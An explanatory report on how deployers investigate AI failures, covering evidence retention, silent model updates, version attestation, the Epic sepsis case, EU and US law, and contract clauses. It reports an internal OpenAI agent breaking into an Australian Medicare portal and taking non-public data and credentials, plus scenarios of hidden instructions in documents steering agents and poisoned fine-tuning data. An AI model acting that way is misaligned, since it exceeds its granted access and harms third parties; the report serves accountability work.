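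In the reporting phase, the firm files its own findings together with the developer's and grades its confidence in each claim separately. It has high confidence that the fine-tuning data was poisoned and medium confidence in its account of how the failure passed through its system. It has low confidence in the claims about behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as a first scaffold, "not a validated standard", and nobody has evaluated it on a set of real investigations. The confidence levels also depend on more than access. They warn against treating training-data attribution as automatic proof, and the developer would have to confirm the result by retraining to justify high confidence. The firm would then have to trust the developer's result. In this story the developer finds the fault in its own data and reports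 it, but a real developer facing a lawsuit would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

The firm's findings are more useful than their medium grade suggests. If the policy checks ran as configured and an unauthorised transaction still went through, the checks were too weak, whatever caused the steering. The firm can tighten them on the first day without the developer's help. It should also keep the suspicious document out of the store, because even if the document can't cause the steering alone, it might do so in combination with the poisoned fine-tuning.

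### Evidence that disappears and evidence that stays with the developer

Investigators of ordinary computer incidents collect the shortest-lived evidence first, beginning with the processor's memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems.

| Evidence, from shortest-lived to most lasting | What it takes to recover it |
|---|---|
| 1. Activations and other working data on the graphics processor | Recording set up before the incident, since later requests overwrite the data |
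| 2. The full text that the model received, with instructions and retrieved documents | A log or interception at the time of the request |
| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A capture that was already running |
| 4. The memory of the servers and agent software | Memory forensics, which copes poorly with AI software so far |
| 5. Logs of requests and responses | Logging that somebody had turned on |
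| 6. The retrieval store | A snapshot from before the documents changed |
| 7. Records of an agent's actions, and its memory | Agent software that keeps them |
| 8. Weights and saved versions of the model | The cooperation of whoever holds them |
| 9. Training data and records of how the model was made | The cooperation of the original developer |

Suppose a customer complains to the bank three weeks after the assistant quoted a wrong limit. If the bank didn't log the full text that the model received, nobody can recover it, and staff may since have replaced the lending guide in the retrieval store. The weights and training data probably still exist, but they are on the developer's servers, where the bank can't reach them.

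Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence that best explains a cause is often the hardest for the party first affected to obtain. This is true of faults that arise in training, such as poisoned data, but less true of the bank's outdated guide. The best evidence in that case is the text the model received (second row of the table). The bank assembles most of that text itself and can log it without anyone's permission.

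Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors, and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement, which arise from a combination of the first two. System factors, such as training data and learning methods, are mostly visible to the developer. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, an unavailable tool or a malicious web page, are mostly visible to the deployer. Ezell and colleagues therefore want both developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and to give them to investigators on request.

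### Silent updates

The bank replays the failed conversation to test a suspected cause. But the developer may have changed the model since the conversation took place, in which case the bank would be testing a different model from the one that failed.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure linking it to a named version and date. The change can be to the model's weights, but also to the system prompt, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model receives each request. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and APIs of nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a list showing which version each general name currently stood for. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat"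 through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one described in its safety evaluation. The version name in a response is the developer's own statement. A fixed random seed reduces chance variation within one version but doesn't guarantee that the service still runs that version. Abraham and Bucknall could see only what the companies publish, and one person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. Their study doesn't measure how often developers change models without saying so.

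Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure this from outside. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Every hour, the researchers sent a single letter, "x", and asked for a single token in reply. They compared the average log probabilities from one day with those from the next:

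S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i − b̄_i|

n is the number of tokens compared, ā_i is token i's average log probability in the first period, and b̄_i is its average in the second. Suppose three tokens average −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 on Monday and −1.4, −0.4 and −5.0 on Tuesday. The differences are 1.2, 1.6 and 1.0, so S is about 1.27. The averages always fluctuate a little, partly because a request's result depends on which other requests the server processes at the same time. The researchers therefore reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean.

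Researchers tracked 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with publicly available weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. The researchers detected none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of these added that it made changes regularly.

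The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At a steady rate, the chance of at least one change would be about 7% within a month of an incident and 19% within three months. These figures are rough, because the rate varied greatly between providers and nobody has confirmed the changes. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the replies, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

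Some undisclosed changes have caused public incidents. In 2025, the system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X was altered three times. Chauvin and colleagues report that the company blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. Ezell and colleagues report that in one of these cases Grok brought up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A business that used the same service and studied only its own prompts would have found nothing wrong.

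Asking the model which version it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models usually knew their family name but gave unreliable answers about their size, and that a system prompt could often make one model claim to be another. They also trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a quantized copy, which stores its weights less precisely to save money. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Even a detected difference is weak evidence of deception, because honest providers alter their outputs too. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at a technology company, points out that they do so through undocumented settings and default instructions.

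Even if the model may have changed since the incident, the bank can test whether the outdated guide causes errors now. It should alternate runs of the original conversation with runs that use the current guide, all on the same day. If the outdated guide produces the wrong limit in 35 of 100 runs and the current guide in none, the outdated guide causes errors in today's model, and the bank should remove it. If neither version produces the error, the outdated guide may still have caused the original one, because the developer may have replaced the model that misread it.

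### What an attestation would have to prove

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing capability "model version attestation", meaning a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) specifies what the developer's part of such a record could contain: a timestamp and hashes of the weights, the rules that steer or filter the output, the settings for choosing words and the serving code. For an incident, the record would also have to identify the customer's request and the answer. The developer can't vouch for the bank's retrieval store, so the bank would have to add its own hash of the documents.

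The simplest technique is a signed receipt for each response. *AEX* (2026) proposes receipts that work with existing APIs and show which organisation vouched for a particular answer to a particular request. If the developer later disputed what its service had returned, the bank could produce the receipt. But a signature doesn't prove which weights the developer used.

Trusted hardware provides stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the computer's operating system. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the hardware measures the code and data it loads, usually as a chain of hashes, and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The bank could compare this measurement with the one published for the approved model. It would still have to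 trust the manufacturer, and somebody would have to keep the list of approved measurements up to date. Cloud companies already sell such hardware, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered this protection through its model API. By the paper's estimate, companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

A third technique would use mathematical proof instead of relying on trusted hardware. Chauvin and colleagues note that earlier cryptographic proofs took several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters, far too long for a customer waiting for an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer and that would cover hidden prompts and hidden reasoning without revealing the weights. The proof would tolerate small numerical differences, so it would show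 that nearly all of the computation matched the declared model. The technique remains a proposal, and no large developer is known to use it.

Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and lets customers keep using earlier ones. Keeping the old version available matters as much as identifying it. The bank could learn from an attestation which model failed, but it couldn't replay the conversation if the developer had deleted that model.

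### Three companies, none at fault

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes three hypothetical failures that nobody can explain, even though no company is necessarily lying. In one, a call centre promises free returns because of a hidden instruction in the deployer's FAQ database, where neither supplier looks.

The second example involves a factory. Company A develops a model, Company B builds it into a planning agent, and Company C lets the agent create production plans and order shipments. The agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and, overnight, ships goods that nobody ordered. Company A says the model is normal, and Company B says the command was unexpected. Both statements can be true. A model that follows instructions in its input may pass all of Company A's tests, because it was built to follow instructions. The fault lies in letting the agent treat a sentence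 in a report as an order, and each company can regard that as another company's decision.

In the third scenario, Company E fine-tunes Company D's model for Company F using data from several sources, some of it mislabelled. The resulting assistant gives wrong instructions, which damage Company F's relationship with a business partner. Company D correctly maintains that its original model has no fault. Company E can't say where the bad labels came from because it never created the necessary training logs.

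These invented stories illustrate that a finding of "no fault found" covers only the part that the company examined, though they can't show how common such deadlocks are. Company C could learn more by running the agent again on the same report with the suspicious sentence removed. Company F could ask for the original and fine-tuned models to be tested on the same questions. If only the fine-tuned model made errors, the companies would know which stage to investigate, even without the training logs.

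### Epic's sepsis model

An old case from medicine shows how much a deployer can learn with black-box access. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many US hospitals, supplied a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was a form of logistic regression, a weighted sum that people can in principle read, but hospitals couldn't read it because Epic kept it proprietary.

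In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic objected that the study hadn't included the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

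The researchers needed only the scores and the patients' records to establish that the model performed poorly at their hospital, but finding out why was harder. In 2022, the medical news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model. The new version relied less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model that uses these orders may partly repeat their suspicion.

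Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, published evidence of this problem in 2024. In records from before the revision, the model's AUROC was about 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to about chance when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. These results don't apply to the revised model, but they show that outsiders can narrow down a cause by choosing which predictions to count. Only Epic could read the formula and change it.

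### The Medicare portal breach

A person or organisation harmed by an AI system may be neither its developer nor its deployer. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had no contract with OpenAI for this work and did not know it was taking place.

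Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to the Australian parliament:

- **19 June, Australian time:** after failing to obtain non-public data from another health agency, the agent enters the Medicare portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing records of past training and evaluation.
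- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** the agency confirms the vulnerability.

The prime minister's office and several security bodies did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI had sent that email 84 days after the first access and at least 29 days after documenting the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained of OpenAI's delay, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

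OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Waiting has some merit, since a false alarm wastes the recipient's time and a vague one may be impossible to act on. But the extra weeks didn't produce a reliable account. The September email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords, keys and similar secrets). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company later said that the model had retrieved credentials, but no individual patient records. An agency that knows its credentials were stolen can replace them at once, without knowing anything about the model that took them.

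Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon conceded it is better to inform affected parties "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had the server that the agent entered, but only OpenAI had records of the agent's task and actions. OpenAI found the breach because it had kept those records, but searching them was expensive. In the week before the hearing, it said it was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

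In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. A short first notice could state when the access happened, which system was involved, what the agent may have taken or changed, and which of these points remain unconfirmed. The agency could then save its server logs before they expired, while OpenAI continued to investigate.

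### Sharing evidence without giving away the model

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A model's weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and whoever steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Even small disclosures can reveal more than a developer intends. Some APIs let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and researchers showed that this setting could reveal a model's full set of token probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that several large providers then removed or restricted the setting. Logs and training data may contain other customers' private information. Describing a security flaw before it is fixed may help attackers exploit it.

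The same caution can leave a deployer unable to protect its customers. If a developer withholds log probabilities to protect its model, deployers lose an inexpensive way to notice a silent update. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it by restricting competitors. A bank may have to keep its assistant switched off because nobody will tell it whether the model changed, even though it has no interest in learning the developer's secrets.

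In most incidents, the bank needs answers to narrow questions rather than access to the weights. For example, it may need to know whether the model, its hidden instructions or its filters changed between two dates, and whether other clients have reported the same error. The developer could also replay the failed conversation on a saved copy of the old version and report how often the wrong limit appeared. This takes little effort and discloses almost nothing about the model, but the bank must trust a company that may be at fault.

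*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an arrangement that needs less trust, in which an auditor's test runs on a developer's model inside trusted hardware. The developer doesn't reveal the model, and the hardware publishes only a combined result, linked to hashes of the model and the test. The bank could use this to check a repair on thousands of conversations. It is less suited to finding an unknown cause, because an investigator usually wants to look at surprising individual answers before deciding what to test next.

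Under supervised access, a developer lets outside experts examine its records on its own premises and under agreed rules. The METR and Redwood investigators worked this way at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. They could read the agents' original reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have obtained from its own servers, but the agreed scope left out the agents' training. A bank and the developer could jointly appoint an expert to do the same, who would read other customers' records where necessary and report only the findings that concern the incident.

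When the fault may lie between companies, a joint investigation can test combinations that no company could test alone. In the call-centre case, Company I would supply the FAQ database as it stood on the day and a clean backup. Companies G and H would supply the original and the fine-tuned model, each on its own servers. The three would then put the same customer questions to all four combinations, 50 times each:

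| | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean FAQ database | 0 of 50 promise free returns | 0 of 50 |
| Database from the day of the incident | 46 of 50 | 48 of 50 |

With these invented results, the database is the cause, and the fine-tuning made little difference. Company I should restore the backup and find out who altered the file. Companies G and H both learn that their models follow instructions hidden in documents, which neither had found when testing its own part. If the original model had promised free returns in only 2 of 50 runs, Company H would have had to explain why its fine-tuning made the model so much more likely to follow such instructions.

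## What can a deployer demand by law or contract?

When the bank's assistant quotes wrong mortgage limits and the decisive evidence is on the developer's servers, the bank depends on the developer's goodwill unless a law or contract entitles it to that evidence. EU law covers this in unusual detail, but it mostly gives deployers instructions and records. The clearest rights to an explanation belong to the customer, and the bank may have to provide that explanation. The bank therefore needs contracts to obtain much of the evidence for an investigation.

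### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's credit model is high-risk. An assistant that only repeats figures from a lending guide probably isn't, although one that works out how much a particular customer can borrow is closer to being high-risk.

What the bank can demand also depends on its role. If it buys a finished credit-scoring system, it is a deployer. If it builds an assistant on another company's model and runs it under its own name, it is also the assistant's "provider", which gives it more duties but lets it demand more from the model's developer.

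| Article | Who owes what to whom | Explanation or record? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider must build a high-risk system that logs events automatically | Record |
| 13 | The provider owes the deployer instructions, including information for interpreting outputs | General guidance, but no account of a particular failure |
| 25 | The original provider or supplier owes information and technical access to the company responsible for a high-risk system | Documents and access |
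| 26 | The deployer must monitor the system, keep its logs and report problems to the provider and the authorities | Record and notice |
| 53 and Annex XII | The developer of a general-purpose model owes documentation to companies that build on it | Documents |
| 73 | The provider owes the authorities a report of any serious incident | Report, followed by an investigation |
| 86 | The deployer owes an explanation to a person whom a decision affects | Explanation |

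Deployers and providers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But Article 12 does not specify in detail what a credit system must record, so a log could comply and still lack the full text that a language model received.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier might argue that this requirement doesn't apply to an opaque model because the model has no such ability.

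When something goes wrong, the bank must report to others before it can expect information itself. If it identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend use. Under Article 20, a provider that learns of such a risk must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. This duty is the closest the Act comes to giving a deployer a joint investigation, but it applies only to high-risk systems.

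#### Duties along the supply chain

A deployer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, then requires the original provider to give the new provider adequate technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted technical access for testing.

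The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If a developer put this in its standard terms, a bank that adapted the developer's general assistant to judge loan applications would take on a provider's duties without a right to the developer's help.

The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus added breaches of these duties to the offences that carry fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

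If a bank buys a credit-scoring system that Company B built on Company A's model, the two companies must agree on what A will show B. The bank only uses the finished system, so it is not a party to that agreement. It benefits only if its own contract requires B to use its rights under that agreement after an incident and share the results.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Under Article 53, they must give companies that build on their models the documentation listed in Annex XII, which covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, maximum input size and acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, commits signatories to answering these companies' requests for further information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The bank could use the documentation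 to choose a model or set sensible limits on its assistant, but not to find out why the assistant quoted a particular figure.

#### Serious incidents

Most mortgage errors don't require a report under Article 73, which applies to serious incidents. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination by a credit model could qualify, but one wrong figure from a chatbot usually wouldn't.

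The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, so the Act doesn't require it to wait for a full explanation. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, since a hasty repair might destroy evidence.

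The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, authority over most AI systems developed by the same company as their underlying model. The AI Office can order a company to give access to its system, explain it and retain data. A deployer has no such power, but it can complain to the authorities. If a national authority refers the matter to the AI Office, the Office has up to four months to decide whether to act, which is too slow for a bank deciding whether to keep an assistant running.

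### Which duties apply now

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Articles 12, 13, 20, 25 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit assessment, recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

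The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Article 53 documentation is therefore the main item on the list that a company building its own assistant can demand today.

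On paper, Articles 73 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III and both articles are in another chapter. But both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Neither article, then, probably has much effect until December 2027, though a refused applicant could argue otherwise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission consulted on draft guidance for Article 73 in September 2025 but had not published the final version when the timeline appeared.

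Many credit systems may be exempt from the high-risk requirements even in 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the new start date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. The recitals of the Omnibus extend this exemption to every unit of the same type and model. A supplier that sold its first credit-scoring system in 2026 could therefore sell the same design to another bank in 2029 without meeting the requirements. This gives suppliers a reason to describe updates as minor. A bank should not assume that its existing system will come with the logs and instructions described in the Act.

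### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

EU data protection law already gives customers a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, so they don't have to wait for the AI Act. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) defines what that explanation must contain.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Despite the refusal, the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the company owed her more information, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the decision, and the dispute eventually reached the EU's highest court.

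The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. A mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

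The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. A plausible account that doesn't match the real calculation fails the test, and the Court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the real result differed from the one it had disclosed. The bank can give the suggested explanation even if the model is opaque, by rerunning the refused application with lower credit use and telling the customer at what level the decision changes. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require the version of the model that made the decision.

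#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected its method. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the explanation against other cases. This disclosure would have exposed the company's method and other people's data.

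The Court ruled that a company that considers information protected must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule, as Austrian law had done. The review procedure resembles the supervised access that outside investigators had at OpenAI, since a neutral party checks the evidence without publishing it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities. The ruling came more than five years after the Austrian court's decision, so the procedure is too slow to help during an incident.

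#### What the bank gets from the ruling

The ruling gives rights to the customer and duties to the company that controls the data processing. A bank that uses a bought model to reject loan applications automatically can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that the model is too complex or that the supplier won't explain it, so it has to secure the supplier's help in advance.

The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A chatbot's wrong statement about a mortgage limit probably isn't such a decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, will be broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that staff make based on a high-risk system's output. The deployer will have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, the European consumer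 organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

Neither right requires a diagnosis. A bank could correctly tell an applicant that a missed payment led to the refusal without knowing that an error in the training data had given missed payments too much weight.

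### Credit refusals in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used neural networks, and it still requires this. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant did not reach the lender's minimum score is not sufficient.

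The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among other applicants and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant receives 12 points for payment history against an average of 30, 20 for the age of accounts against 25, and 18 for credit use against 28. The shortfalls are 18, 5 and 10 points, so the lender would list payment history first and credit use second.

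The US notice identifies what counted most against the applicant, while the explanation the European court suggested could identify a change that would have reversed the decision. Under the bank's five-line credit rule, for example, an applicant with a missed payment could have obtained the loan by reducing credit use from 30% to 19%. A notice that listed only the missed payment would be accurate but would not reveal this. The two kinds of explanation can differ more with an opaque model, because attributions that compare an applicant with the average don't reliably show what a change would do.

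The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the rule to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't state specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and circulars were never binding law, so neither circular is a safe basis for a claim today. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars.

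### What to put in the contract

The mortgage assistant may be neither high-risk nor making automated decisions, so the bank's rights come mainly from its contract. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that developers have no standard mechanism for disclosing evidence to outside investigators. The bank therefore has to specify in the contract what the developer will keep and hand over. The periods below are examples.

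| Clause | Question it would let the bank answer |
|---|---|
| Log retention: the developer keeps its records of each request for 12 months | What did the model receive and return, including text the bank couldn't see? |
| Notice of changes to weights, hidden instructions, filters or routing | Did anything change on the developer's side before the first wrong answer? |
| Version pinning: the developer keeps each version available for six months after replacing it | Does the failed conversation still fail on the version that produced it? |
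| Incident deadline: first notice within 24 hours | Have other clients reported this fault, and should we suspend the service now? |
| Investigator access: an agreed expert may examine records and run tests | Is the fault in the model, or in settings that only the developer can inspect? |
| Component inventory | Does our system contain a part that has failed elsewhere? |

**Log retention.** How long logs are kept should depend on how late a failure might be discovered. A customer might discover the wrong limit only when the bank makes its final offer, months after the conversation. By the time OpenAI reported the Medicare portal breach, an agency that kept its logs for only 30 days would have had none left from the time of the first access. As soon as the bank suspects an incident, it should also be able to order the developer to preserve specific records. Keeping logs longer puts customers'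 data at more risk, which the bank can reduce by encrypting old records and allowing access only for investigations.

Notice of changes should cover the whole service, because a model can behave differently under the same name. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, including its public model Claude Fable 5. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block a method of bypassing the safeguards. Deployers that resumed service that day were therefore using a changed filter under the same model name.

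A pinning clause would not have kept Fable 5 available despite a government order, so the bank also needs a tested fallback, such as a second model or human advisers. Pinning a version may also leave a known weakness unfixed. The contract could let the developer make urgent security changes immediately, provided it describes them within a day and keeps the earlier version for supervised replay.

A first incident notice can be useful without an explanation, but it needs to state when the problem began, which versions it affects and which facts remain unconfirmed. The contract should define "incident" broadly enough to include seriously wrong answers, since many standard definitions cover only security breaches and outages.

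The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include help during a technology incident, either free or at a price fixed in advance. For critical or important functions, the contracts must also give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. The Act wasn't written with wrong answers from a language model in mind, which is another reason for the bank to supply its own definition of an incident.

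The bank mainly needs an investigator to be able to replay failed conversations on the preserved version. The contract should say who may do this, how quickly the developer must give them access and who pays. It should also cover the developer's suppliers, because otherwise a developer that is only an intermediary can truthfully say it has no access to the underlying model.

The bank's contract with the developer should say which employee may suspend which function without waiting for the developer's consent. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element in cases of informational, economic or societal harm was mostly legal or institutional, not technical. The models' labels are only rough evidence, but the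 finding fits the bank's situation.

The contract should also say what to save before a shutdown. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements for stopping a system in only seven. None gives a complete account of what people must preserve or when a system may restart.

Getting any of these clauses depends on bargaining power. A large bank may negotiate them, while a small firm usually has to accept standard terms. The small firm can still log everything it sends and receives, and choose a model version identified by date. It can also run a model with publicly available weights on its own servers and keep that exact version as long as it likes. It would then have to pay for the hardware and expertise, and in most cases it would still lack the training data.

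### Component inventories

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists the components in a piece of software, with their suppliers and versions. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, a company with an SBOM can quickly check whether it is affected. Cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries have been developing an "SBOM for AI", which would also cover models and datasets.

For the bank's assistant, the inventory could list the base model, any fine-tuned version, the fine-tuning datasets, the separate model that searches the retrieval store, the filters and the loan calculator. Each entry would have a version, a supplier and preferably a hash. In the Japanese institute's example of mislabelled training data, Company E couldn't say where the bad labels came from. An inventory with an entry for each dataset would have given the companies a list of sources to check.

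An inventory shows what a system contains, but not how the parts behave together. For example, it would not show that the assistant misreads an outdated table. It also becomes misleading as soon as a supplier changes a component without updating the list. The bank should therefore link the inventory to the change notices and save a dated copy with each release. It should also add its own documents, such as last year's lending guide, because suppliers will not list them.

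### What developers disclose

AI developers now disclose less to the public, by one prominent measure. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford researchers, scores large developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

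The fall is partly due to the researchers revising the indicators and adding companies. The index also measures only public information, so a developer with a low score may tell its customers more in private. But the range of scores, from 14 to 95, suggests that developers could technically disclose much of what they keep secret.

Public documents also don't show how well a supplier could support an investigation. A buyer can test this before signing by asking each supplier to replay one test conversation on last month's version and produce the complete record of the request. A supplier that can't do this for a prospective customer is unlikely to manage it during an incident.
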